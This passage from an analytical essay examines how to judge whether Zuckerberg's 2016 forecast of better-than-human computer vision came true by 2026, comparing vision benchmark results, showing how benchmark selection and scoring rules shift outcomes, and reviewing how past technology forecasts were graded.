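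Six months after Google's announcement, a related question opened on a public forecasting site. Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019) is due to close on 29 December 2030. These are three of its community estimates:

| Date of estimate | Median date for a solution |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 25 August 2026 |
| October 2025 | 6 October 2026 |
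| June 2026 | 13 November 2027 |

The estimate moved about 13 months later over the last eight months, which looks more like forecasters reacting to the passage of time than to research. In June 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with 79 forecasters, only two more than in December 2024.

The older estimate was also partly out of date when it appeared. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a lower quartile of 29 July 2024, so at least a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed without a solution. Presumably many forecasters had not updated forecasts they made years before. Removing that quarter moves the median to the old 62.5th percentile, which is about halfway between the old median of August 2026 and the upper quartile of July 2029, or around the start of 2028. Someone who did this calculation in 2024 would have come close to the estimate made in June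 2026 without any new information about vision.

A judge should read such a date together with the question's resolution criteria. If they require somebody to win the Google contest, the date is partly a forecast of whether Google will ever run it. If an equivalent test is enough, somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent. Either way, a judge can't use the median to tell whether machines have matched people, because machines could make fewer errors than people long before they solve the problem in the sense of making no confident errors.

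### Did the forecast promise this?

The best argument for including adversarial pictures is that errors on them seem to be failures to see. If a change that people can't detect makes a system label a school bus an ostrich, the system was arguably not recognizing the bus by the features that make it a bus. The problem was also public well before Zuckerberg's remarks, since Salvatore and colleagues date its discovery to a 2014 paper, so a forecaster who wanted to exclude such pictures could have done so.

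Still, hardly anybody on an earnings call would have had that paper in mind. People judge eyesight by how well someone sees ordinary things. Opticians don't study a patient's brain to design a chart that it will misread, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans can't see. A forecast that machines will be "better than people" at seeing doesn't naturally imply that they will withstand an attack that nobody has been able to try on people.

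The strict adversarial reading also has a practical problem. Resolving it would require knowing what people would have answered for every permitted alteration, and no judge knows that. The machine's 73.71 per cent probably falls short of human performance, since people would have to be far easier to fool than anyone has yet shown for it to be a match. The evidence can't settle the question, and it may still be unable to long after the machine's score improves.

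Zuckerberg's spam example supports a milder requirement. Spammers don't usually have the filter's code, and they aren't limited to changes of 3 per cent. Their pictures also have to remain readable to the intended recipients. The job reading can cover this if the job includes pictures that spammers send after learning what gets through. A company could test it by giving human moderators and its filter the same month of uploads and comparing how much harm their mistakes do. This doesn't require access to the moderators' brains, and for a forecast about services that people use, it is a fairer test of robustness than RobustBench.

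## Checking simple and fine-grained visual tasks

Multimodal models also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. During 2026 the leading models still miscounted objects, misread clocks and lost track of lines where they crossed. Such mistakes matter most for the no-easy-failure reading, which covers everything that ordinary people find easy. A judge who applies this reading needs a human score for each task and needs to know whether the test's makers picked questions because models got them wrong.

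### Puzzles with a measured human score

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) is a test with a human score for every kind of question. The researchers used textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to choose 22 kinds of puzzle that need little language or background knowledge. They collected about 4,000 pictures from the internet and ended up with 388 questions, each checked by two experts. Nothing in their account suggests that they dropped questions because models could already answer them.

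Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test and averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 per cent over three runs, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2. These are the results for some of the puzzles that involve counting, following lines and comparing shapes:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
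|---|---|---|---|
| Count same patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Find the different | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Find the same | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |

People scored at least 95 per cent on 12 of the 22 kinds of puzzle, so those 12 can be counted as easy. No model reached 95 per cent on any of them, and the closest was Gemini, with 83.3 per cent on lines observation. Telling near-identical shapes apart isn't among the 12, because adults make too many mistakes at it. Each kind has only about 18 questions on average, so one or two more human mistakes would take some puzzles off the list. The models would still be far behind, since adults counted every stack of blocks correctly and the best model got only about one in five right.

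Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 points, or four questions, worse than the six-year-olds. Since the three-year-olds scored below a model that fails half the full test, the abstract's claim that even three-year-olds solve the tasks effortlessly can't be quite right.

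Clock reading shows how much can depend on the threshold for counting a task as something people can do. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, gives the best model score on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, as 50.6 per cent, by GPT-5.4. The human score is 90.1 per cent in the text and 90.7 in the chart. People misread nearly one clock in ten, so these clocks can't all be easy. The model's failure counts if the threshold is a human score of 90 per cent, but not if it is 95. A judge who sets the threshold after seeing these scores can therefore choose whether the failure counts.

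### Questions chosen to be easy for people

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), by a team based mainly at the Chinese company ByteDance, collects 2,876 questions meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. One group of annotators wrote short-answer questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and reworded them until each had a single answer that the picture alone supports. Three other adults then answered each question separately, without seeing any model's answer. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in on the picture but not edit it.

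A question passed if all three were right. If one of them had made a careless mistake, the team could still keep the question after a further review. The team also removed or rewrote questions that someone could answer without the picture. They then tested the remaining questions on models and removed those the models had saturated.

Eight models then had three tries at each question, and Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the three answers was right. The table shows the top three models:

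| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| Reading text content | 137 | 45.3% | 42.3% | 35.8% |
| Recognizing characters | 484 | 53.9% | 66.9% | 59.5% |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 89.9% | 84.2% | 79.8% |
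| All questions | 2,876 | 65.6% | 63.9% | 58.4% |

Counting is the weakest ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and no other model did better at it. But counting questions make up less than 5 per cent of the total. Of the roughly 989 questions GPT-6 Astra left unsolved, about 95 involved counting and about 550 involved reading text. In one of the reading questions, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and the model answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times. A careful human reader would copy the word as written, though many people miss misspellings too.

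Some of the questions don't look very easy. One asks how many rings in a picture have the same color as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Unless the layout offers a shortcut, a person would have to find almost two rings a second, without making a mistake, to finish within a minute. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121.

Three correct answers are also fairly weak evidence that people in general can answer a question. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 1,000 candidate questions right. All three reviewers will get about 729 of them right (0.9³ × 1,000), but new people will get only 90 per cent of those right. Su and colleagues report no overall human score, and a judge shouldn't assume it is 100 per cent.

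### When a benchmark keeps the failures

Removing the questions that models can already answer has a bigger effect. Suppose there are 10,000 questions that people find easy, and model X answers 9,700 of them correctly. A team that wants a hard benchmark removes those 9,700 and keeps the other 300. X then scores zero on the benchmark, or near zero if it retakes the test and gets a few right by luck. X still answers 97 per cent of the original questions correctly, but somebody who saw only the benchmark score would think it was almost blind.

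Model Y also answers 97 per cent of the 10,000 questions correctly. If Y's mistakes are independent of X's, Y gets about 291 of the 300 questions X got wrong right. If Y shares half of X's mistakes, it gets 150 right. So two equally accurate models score 50 or 97 points apart on the benchmark, only because the team used X to choose the questions.

The same thing would happen to people. The five trained labelers in the study by Shankar and colleagues all got the same ten ImageNet pictures wrong, so they would score zero on a benchmark of those pictures.

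A judge can partly undo the selection if the team reports how many questions it removed. Let k be the share of candidate questions that the team kept and s a model's score on them. If the model would have answered all the removed questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole set of candidates is

A = 1 − k(1 − s)

For X, k is 0.03 and s is 0, which gives 97 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, s is 0.656. If Su and colleagues kept half of their candidates, the model could have solved up to 82.8 per cent of the full set, and if they kept a tenth, up to 96.6 per cent. They don't report k, the share they kept. They also don't name the models they used for screening or define "saturated", and they acknowledge that this leaves the effect on the rankings unknown.

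If GPT-6 Astra could solve 95 per cent of all the counting candidates but only 27.5 per cent of the ones the team kept, then k, the share kept, could be at most 0.05 / 0.725, or 6.9 per cent. The team would have had to start with about 1,900 valid counting questions and discard nearly 1,800. That is possible, but it would be a lot of work to throw away. BabyVision also found a large gap in counting in January, apparently without such screening, so selection probably explains only part of the low score.

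### What a hand-picked failure can refute

The selection problem doesn't prevent a counterexample from refuting the claim that there is no task people solve and machines fail. The claim is universal, so one counterexample is enough, however somebody found it. If an official says that no bridge in the county is unsafe, an inspector can prove the official wrong by visiting only the bridges with visible cracks and finding one that is about to collapse. This wouldn't show what share of the bridges are unsafe, but the inspector doesn't need to know that to refute the claim.

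A counterexample can count against a forecast as long as it is a task rather than a single picture. HumanSightBench includes a picture of a little fox looking to the left, and four leading models answered in all three tries that it was looking at the viewer. If one such picture were enough to count as a failure, a machine could pass only by never making a mistake that people avoid. No machine is likely to manage that, and people would fail the reverse test because they make mistakes that machines avoid.

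That is why the no-easy-failure reading applies to kinds of task and has a threshold. To show that a model scores below 95 per cent on counting, a judge needs counting questions that nobody filtered by whether models could answer them. The 131 questions in HumanSightBench were filtered this way, so on their own they only suggest which kinds of task to test. A judge could then have someone write new questions about, say, crowded pictures of similar objects, and give them to people and models without first using a model to screen them.

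BabyVision's results are already close to this. Its block-counting puzzles are a describable kind of task, and adults got them all right, while the best model in January 2026 got 20.5 per cent. On the no-easy-failure reading, machines had not matched human vision then, if counting blocks in a drawing is on the list of tasks. Someone could object that it is more a puzzle than an everyday use of the eyes.

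The selected questions are of little use for the average and job readings. A company that wants software to describe its customers' photos needs to know how often the software will be wrong on those photos. X would be wrong on 3 per cent of easy questions, but the company could not tell that from its score of zero on the benchmark. Su and colleagues warn against using their scores to estimate how common errors are in everyday use.

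### Tries, markers and picture sizes

The size of the gap also depends on the scoring rule. HumanSightBench passed a question only if all three people were right, but it counts a question as solved if at least one of a model's three answers is right. Suppose model A always solves the same 60 questions out of 100, and model B has a 50 per cent chance of solving any question on each try. On a single try, A scores 60 per cent and B averages 50. If one right answer in three tries is enough, A still scores 60, but B averages 87.5. If all three answers have to be right, B's average drops to 12.5. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick the right one out of three, so the single-try score matters more for most practical purposes.

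Su and colleagues report only three-try scores, but these limit what the single-try averages could be. GPT-6 Astra's single-try average lies between 21.9 per cent, if it got each solved question right exactly once, and 65.6 per cent, if it got each one right all three times. For counting, the limits are 9.2 and 27.5 per cent. BabyVision's scores are single-try averages, so its 49.7 per cent can't be compared directly with the three-try score of 65.6 per cent on HumanSightBench.

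In both tests, a language model marks the answers. Chen and colleagues found that theirs always agreed with human markers, while Su and colleagues report no such check. A lenient marker inflates scores more when a model gets three tries. If the marker accepts 2 per cent of wrong answers, a model that is always wrong will score 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³). This error is too small to matter much here, and a marker is unlikely to confuse 78 with 106.

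Picture size is harder to allow for. Su and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the pictures at their original size but resized them for Qwen-3.8-Max, which scored only 1.7 points lower. Resizing can blur small print and thin lines, so Qwen-3.8-Max might have come first with the originals. No model was tested with both original and resized pictures, so how much resizing affected the scores is unknown. The human reviewers always had the originals and could zoom in.

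*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter scoring rule. A model describes a picture in words, and a second model checks the description against a list of essential facts, about four per picture. If the description gets one of them wrong, it scores zero. A model that gets each fact right 95 per cent of the time would score zero on nearly a fifth of its descriptions, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. The best of 25 models scored 70.07 per cent. People might do badly under this rule too, because the facts come from reference descriptions that average 770 words, and few people would write that much about a picture.

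### Letting the model use tools

Tools can affect scores more than any of this. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published two BabyVision scores for its Qwen3.8-27B model in August 2026. The model got 65.7 per cent on its own and 85.6 per cent with a code interpreter, which lets it write and run programs while answering. For the older Qwen3.7-Plus, the interpreter raised the score only from 64.7 to 70.4 per cent.

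Whether to count the higher score depends on what the forecast was about. A buyer cares whether the whole system gets the right answer, and Burnell and colleagues would include built-in tools. But a program that measures the pixels may be doing the visual task for the model. People would also count rings of one color more accurately if they could use software to highlight them.

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), by contrast, prevents programs from reading the picture. It gives models 54 classic computer vision tasks, such as outlining cell nuclei or marking what has changed between two pictures. The model can look at the picture as often as its time allows, zoom in and overlay a grid. It then has to write a program that draws the answer. The researchers run that program on a computer that doesn't have the picture, so everything in the drawing has to come from what the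 model saw.

Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 65.2 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. All ten models scored higher for getting the rough content right than for placing it accurately to the pixel, with gaps of 14.0 to 36.4 points. For example, a model may detect that a chair has moved but draw its outline in the wrong place.

Some tasks require drawing things the picture doesn't show, such as the background behind an object or the next frame of a video. No person could draw those exactly, so the missing 35 points don't measure how far machines are behind people. The score also depends partly on how hard Tang and colleagues chose to make the tasks. They adjusted the difficulty of the 40 tasks with computer-generated pictures until another model, Kimi K3, scored roughly 25 to 65 points. They chose the 14 tasks with real pictures without looking at any model's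 score.

### How fast the gaps are closing

The gap between models and adults on BabyVision shrank quickly. The best score in January 2026 was Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 49.7 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series came out in February, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, and Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 52.3 and 43.3 per cent for one of its models in two settings. By August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7 per cent without tools and 85.6 per cent with them, reducing the gap from 44.4 points to 28.4 and 8.5 respectively. That model has about a ninetieth of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship that Alibaba (2026) launched the same month.

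Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, had scored only 28.9 per cent. A jump of nearly 37 points could mean that the newer model sees much better, or that its developers trained it on this kind of puzzle. The questions have been public since January, and similar ones aren't hard to find. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more for their own training experiments. A judge should therefore look for improvement on tests released after the model.

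HumanSightBench is such a test for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Fortune (2026) still counted among the flagship models in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, solved 37.2 per cent of the questions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6 per cent. On line tracing, the score rose from 7 of 25 questions to 21 (28 to 84 per cent). On fine-grained discrimination it rose from 46.4 to 83.4 per cent, but on counting only from 10.7 to 27.5 per cent. Selection could exaggerate these gains if Su and colleagues screened the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol or a similar model, because the older model would then be in the position of X and the newer one in that of Y.

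Even so, by the end of 2026 the objection that machines can't follow a line looks outdated, while the objection that they can't count reliably still looks current. For a forecast with a deadline in April 2026, such as Zuckerberg's, these later results can help show what models couldn't do by then, but not what they could. If the best models of November still miscount, the best models of April almost certainly did too. But GPT-6 Astra's success at tracing lines in November doesn't show that any model could do it in April, and the January scores suggest that models still had trouble following a tangled line that month.

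## Reaching a verdict and scoring the forecaster

The ten years in Zuckerberg's forecast ended in April 2026. The evidence from the different tests can go into one table, with a verdict for that month and another for December. "Everyday seeing" here means counting, reading and following a scene as well as naming objects.

| Reading | April 2026 | December 2026 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
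| Average, naming objects only | Met | Met | A classifier beat a very well-trained person on ImageNet in 2022 |
| Worst-condition, naming objects only | Met | Met | EVA-02 beat the average student on all six LAION-C distortions in 2025 |
| Average, everyday seeing | Undetermined | Undetermined | Nobody has compared people and machines on a fair sample of everyday questions |
| Worst-condition, everyday seeing | Undetermined | Undetermined | Models do worse on rotated figures, but there are no human scores |
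| No-easy-failure | Not met | Probably not met | In January, adults counted every stack of blocks and the best model one in five |
| Adversarial | Undetermined, probably not met | Undetermined, probably not met | The best robust accuracy is 73.71 per cent, and nobody can attack people in the same way |
| Job | Undetermined | Undetermined | Nobody has compared what the mistakes of each side cost |

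The verdicts for April 2026 are based on tests from other months. A success in 2022 or 2025 still counts, because the system didn't stop working. Models that miscounted in both January and November almost certainly miscounted in April too.

On this reading, the evidence is weaker for December than for April. GPT-6 Astra did badly on counting questions in November, but Su and colleagues had already removed the questions that models could answer. *CountVideoBench* (2026), a test from October, involves counting the objects in a video. On a sample of 104 videos, twenty people gave the exact number 90.8 per cent of the time, and the best models 26.9 per cent. People and models saw the same ten frames, though people could take as long as they liked. People scored below 95 per cent, however, so the task doesn't count as easy for them at that threshold. A judge who had set the threshold at 90 could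 write "not met" for December too.

If "everyday seeing" means average performance, the verdict depends on which questions people ask about pictures. Suppose machines lead by 5 points on questions like "what is this?" and trail by 44.4 points, their January deficit on BabyVision, on questions that involve counting or following lines. They would then match people overall if counting and line-following questions made up less than about a tenth of the total (5 / 49.4), but nobody has measured that share.

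Machines have met two of the seven readings, but these count only a little in Zuckerberg's favor because naming objects is only part of what he meant. Machines failed one of the other five, and the rest are undetermined. Because a verdict must hold on every admissible reading, the part of his forecast about vision is undetermined, though closer to false than to true. This verdict applies to the claim that computers would be better than people by the deadline, not to his weaker claim that this was possible.

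### What a judge can record

"Undetermined" is an accurate verdict, but people who have bet on a forecast or keep score usually want a different outcome. The judge can instead call the forecast true, false or partly true, annul it, split it into several questions, or hand it to a panel.

The case for "true" is that ImageNet was the best-known test of machine vision in 2016, and machines outperformed people on it years before the forecast's deadline. A judge who accepts this argument is treating performance on one task as a measure of vision in general.

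A verdict of "false" fits the ordinary sense of "better than people" more closely, since six-year-olds still beat the best model on a sample of visual puzzles in January 2026. It also gives forecasters a reason to be precise. But the verdict would have been the same if image recognition had made no progress since 2016, so we learn little from it about whether Zuckerberg had a good sense of where the technology was going.

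Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the question is unclear even though the facts are known. Zuckerberg's remark has both problems, because people disagree about what "better" means and nobody has done the tests that some of the meanings require. Metaculus gives no score in either case, because two careful forecasters could reasonably interpret the same criteria differently, and one of them would get a bad score without having done anything wrong. That is a good reason to protect people who answer somebody else's question, but it doesn't apply to Zuckerberg, who chose the wording himself.

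A verdict of "partly true" doesn't show how much progress was made. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is more informative. It compares actual progress with the AI Futures Project's earlier, detailed scenario of AI progress up to 2027, and finds that progress on the quantitative measures ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Zuckerberg's forecast can't be graded this way because he gave no numbers for the intervening years.

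Splitting the forecast keeps the most information, and the table above already splits it. But whoever chooses the parts can change the total score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a list of predictions in 1999, and Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the ones about 2009 into 172 statements for volunteers to grade. One statement was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel. The next was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two for a single wrong idea about roads.

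A panel can settle a dispute when the wording of a forecast is unclear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two bettors needed an arbiter. This works well for a bet, because both sides can agree to accept the answer. It works less well for a public track record, because the forecaster's score would depend on the choice of panel, and another panel might have answered differently.

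Splitting Zuckerberg's forecast into parts is the best way to judge it, as long as the judge keeps the parts few, says which readings they cover, and counts them together as one forecast.

### How the choice changes a score

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's record is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

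Zuckerberg gave no probability, so any Brier score for him would depend on a number the judge made up. Suppose instead that in 2016 an optimist gave a 70 per cent chance that computers would be better than people at seeing by April 2026, and a skeptic gave 20 per cent.

| Judge's decision | Optimist (70%) | Skeptic (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| False | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Half true, with 0.5 entered as the outcome | 0.04 | 0.09 |
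| Half true, with the scores for true and false averaged | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Annulled | No score | No score |

The optimist's score can be anything from 0.04 to 0.49 on the same facts. The optimist scores better if the judge rules the forecast half right (0.5) than if the judge rules it right (1), because the forecast of 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than to 1.

The two ways of scoring a half-true forecast differ by 0.25 for both people, and would for anyone else. If w is the share of truth that the judge assigns, then

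w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p² = (w − p)² + w(1 − w)

The left side is the average of the two scores, weighted by w. On the right, (w − p)² is the score when the judge enters w as the outcome, and w(1 − w) is the difference between the methods, which is 0.25 when w is one half. The difference doesn't depend on p, so it can't change who did better on the same question, and the optimist beats the skeptic by 0.05 under both methods.

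The 0.25 is the best score anyone can expect when forecasting a coin toss. It applies under averaging because averaging treats the forecast as having one definite meaning that the judge can't identify, with even odds that the forecast came true on that meaning. Entering 0.5 treats half true as the actual outcome, as though the question had asked on what share of visual tasks machines would win, so a forecast of 50 per cent gets a perfect score. Averaging is the better choice when the wording is ambiguous, as it is here. The choice matters most when comparing people who answered different questions. If a tenth of someone's forecasts turn out half true, entering 0.5 instead of averaging improves their average score by 0.025.

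Annulling hard cases can make a record look even better. With averaging, a half-true forecast scores at least 0.25 whatever its probability, so leaving it out improves any record better than 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. If a forecaster averaged 0.108 on 100 clear questions and scored the minimum of 0.25 on ten half-true ones, including the ten would raise the average to 0.121.

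The effect is larger if most of the unclear forecasts would have been judged false. An optimist about technology may have many of these, because a system that only partly works usually falls short of the forecast as written. Suppose an optimist makes 20 forecasts at 70 per cent. Ten have clear outcomes, and seven of those come true, which gives an average score of 0.21. If only three of the ten unclear forecasts would have come true on a strict reading, their average is 0.37 and the average for all 20 is 0.29. Annulling the unclear forecasts leaves the optimist with a score of 0.21 and a record that looks perfectly calibrated.

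Splitting the claim requires probabilities that the forecaster never gave. If the judge applies the optimist's 70 per cent both to naming objects, which came true, and to seeing without easy failures, which didn't, the average score is 0.29, the same as before. Someone who understood the field might have given 90 per cent to the first and 40 per cent to the second, and would have scored 0.085. When a forecaster gives only one number for a vague claim, the judge can't tell whether they had that understanding or were guessing.

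### What happened when judges graded real forecasts

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers in how many years each of 32 tasks would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the median answers six and a half years later. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. An outsider can't check that, so Levermore looked at what the experts had expected to be feasible within five and a half years, allowed one more year to do the work, and counted a task as feasible only if somebody had publicly done it. A task that no laboratory had bothered to attempt, such as beating people at the video game Angry Birds, therefore counted against the experts.

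Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 15, and gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed two judgments after a reader questioned them. He decided that no program had beaten the very best StarCraft players, and that an AI could explain its moves in a computer game. The total stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21.

The whole rise came from explaining moves. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, so StarCraft had 50 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether the verdict is true or false. Explaining moves had 10 per cent, so changing its verdict from false to true raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

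The overall score is also uncertain. If three of the tasks that Levermore counted as done, and that the experts thought unlikely, had not happened, the score would be 0.14. If five more unlikely tasks had happened, it would be 0.34, which is worse than giving every task a 50 per cent chance. These are the extremes that his interval of 7 to 15 allows, but they mean the experts could have been either good or poor forecasters. At 0.21, they did no better than someone who gave every task a 31 per cent chance, the share that happened, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. The rounding may have made the experts look worse than they were.

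Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, graded the same 32 tasks and marked eleven as done. The extra one was writing a high school history essay. Three of the tasks are about vision:

| Task | Experts' median date in 2016 | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Group previously unseen objects into classes | Mid-2020 | Done in 2021 |
| Recognize a new object in real scenes after seeing one labeled picture | 2024 | Not done |
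| Watch a video and produce a new one of the same scene from another angle | 2026 | Done in 2021 |

The article then lists the 32 tasks again to compare them with a 2022 repeat of the survey. This second list marks the video task and speech transcription as not done, which leaves nine achievements instead of eleven. So even a single judge's verdict on a vision task changed within one article.

Alexander also points out that the experts' answers depended on how the survey question was worded. When asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of classifying images, they said 2020. When asked for the chance by 2026, they said 50 per cent. If the task was done in 2021, their answer for 2026 scores 0.25. But in the version that asked for a year, they also gave the task a 90 per cent chance within six and a half years, which would score 0.01. A judge has to choose which answer counts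 as their forecast.

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. It has graded 69 so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate depends on what happens to the partial hits, especially for the latest ten predictions, which had two hits and five partial ones:

| Treatment of partial hits | All 69 predictions | Ten predictions from 2025 |
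|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Full credit | 67% | 70% |
| Leave out | 59% | 40% |

The report publishes the first two rates. In July 2026, before it graded the latest ten, they were 53 and 59 per cent, and full credit would have given 66. Leaving out the partial hits gives a higher overall rate than half credit does, but a lower rate for 2025, when there were more misses than hits.

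The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades its writers' own past predictions, gives a reason for every verdict, and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Some of the full hits deserve suspicion too. In 2021, the writers predicted that a small model would match the best ImageNet accuracy, 90.88 per cent, with a tenth of the parameters. According to the report, a Google model "almost matched" the record with 89.53 per cent. It had 475 million parameters against 2.44 billion, or about a fifth. The model missed both conditions, but the writers recorded a hit. Under their own definition, a prediction earns a partial hit when the result approaches the threshold but doesn't cross it.

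They also give "partial" for different reasons. They gave it to a prediction that deep learning would keep dominating discussion, with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Metaculus would probably have annulled that question. They gave it to a predicted investigation of an AI media company because there was still time for it to happen, but marked a prediction about a billion-dollar training run as a miss, even though they suggested giving it another year. Publishing the reasons is much better than publishing only a percentage, because readers can find such cases and regrade them.

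### How far Kurzweil's graders agreed

Kurzweil claimed that 102 out of 108 of his predictions for 2009 were right, or 127 out of 147 on another count. Armstrong recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. They marked 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, working through the website Youtopia, put the figures at 30 and 57 per cent. Both groups' shares of true or weakly true ratings were far below Kurzweil's own figure of about 90 per cent, but they also differed from each other by 12 points, a large gap for people grading the same statements with nearly the same instructions. The second group could choose which statements to grade, which may explain part of the difference.

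Dan Luu, a programmer, was much harsher in *Futurist predictions*. An article had cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as evidence that 86 per cent were right, but Luu found that only 7 per cent of those on the list were. Luu also graded nine predictions by Steve Yegge, a software engineer, in two ways. Yegge got 4.5 out of nine when Luu judged the words as written, and between seven and eight when Luu gave credit for getting the general direction right. A reader who compares two forecasters' success rates should first check that both judges used the same standard.

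In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported that they found 12 per cent of the predictions true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about 10 per cent. These percentages are shares of the 3,078 grades, not of the predictions. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu on LessWrong, tallies the grades for each prediction, after dropping nine volunteers who had skipped many of them. Three of the 105 predictions were true if the average grade had to round to "true", six if the median grade had to be "true", and 14 if "true" only had to be the most common grade.

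The volunteers agreed moderately well. On the scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of the grades for a prediction averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly and 2 if half the volunteers said "true" and half "false". They were unanimous on five predictions, all of them false. They disagreed on one about cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear. Its most common grade was "true", but many volunteers marked it weakly false or false, probably because they had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. The phrase "better than people" causes the same problem, and adding judges doesn't remove it.

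### Two rules for reading vague words

Judges often use one of two rules of thumb for vague forecasts, reading the words either against the forecaster or as a listener would have at the time. *Assessing Kurzweil* used both in 2013. It told its volunteers not to call an ambiguous statement true just to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, and to ask what someone reading it in 1999 would have imagined. For the later round, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to use their "intuitive assessment" of ambiguous words. Comparing the two rounds can't show how much this changed the grades, because the later one also covered predictions that reached ten years further ahead. The first round had also allowed two extra years for predictions to come true. With the same allowance, a judge couldn't call Zuckerberg's forecast false before April 2028.

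If the judge reads a vague forecast against the forecaster, Zuckerberg's remark was false, because machines failed on at least one admissible reading of it. This rule discourages vagueness, since the forecaster could have avoided the unfavorable reading by being clearer. But suppose a skeptic had said in 2016 that computers would not be better than people at seeing by April 2026. If the judge may use the ImageNet reading against the skeptic, that forecast was false too. Both forecasts would then be wrong even though they contradict each other, and Ann and Ben could never settle their bet.

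The rule also distorts the scoring of probabilities. The optimist who said 70 per cent is scored on a reading under which machines failed and gets 0.49, while the skeptic who said 20 per cent is scored on one under which they succeeded and gets 0.64. Nobody can do better than 0.25, which requires saying 50 per cent. The rule may warn people against making vague claims, but it can't measure how good their forecasts are.

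It is fairer to read a forecast as a listener would have at the time, because both sides of a bet then face the same reading. Press coverage gives some evidence of how listeners understood Zuckerberg. In April 2016, BigDATAwire told readers to expect AI with "human-level perception" between 2021 and 2026, and mentioned a better news feed as a benefit. Computing's *Facebook's Zuckerberg believes AI will 'become better than humans at core senses'* said computers would be better than people at seeing, hearing and language. CIO illustrated progress by noting that such systems had recently struggled to tell a dog from a cat. None of these reports limited the claim to naming objects or suggested that it covered pictures altered to fool a machine. Their readers would probably have expected a computer in 2026 to be able to count the things in an ordinary picture.

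This rule can unfairly hold people responsible for what reporters wrote, so the judge should imagine a listener on the earnings call, not someone who saw only the headlines. Listeners also differ, and a judge in 2026 has to guess what they would have thought about tests that didn't exist at the time.

*Assessing Kurzweil* reduces the guessing by checking whether somebody who believed the prediction at the time could have profited from it. Someone who believed Zuckerberg in 2016 and built a business on sorting photos by their contents would have been well prepared, but someone who planned to replace every person who counts stock on shelves from pictures might have been disappointed. The result therefore depends on the use, much as it does under the job reading.

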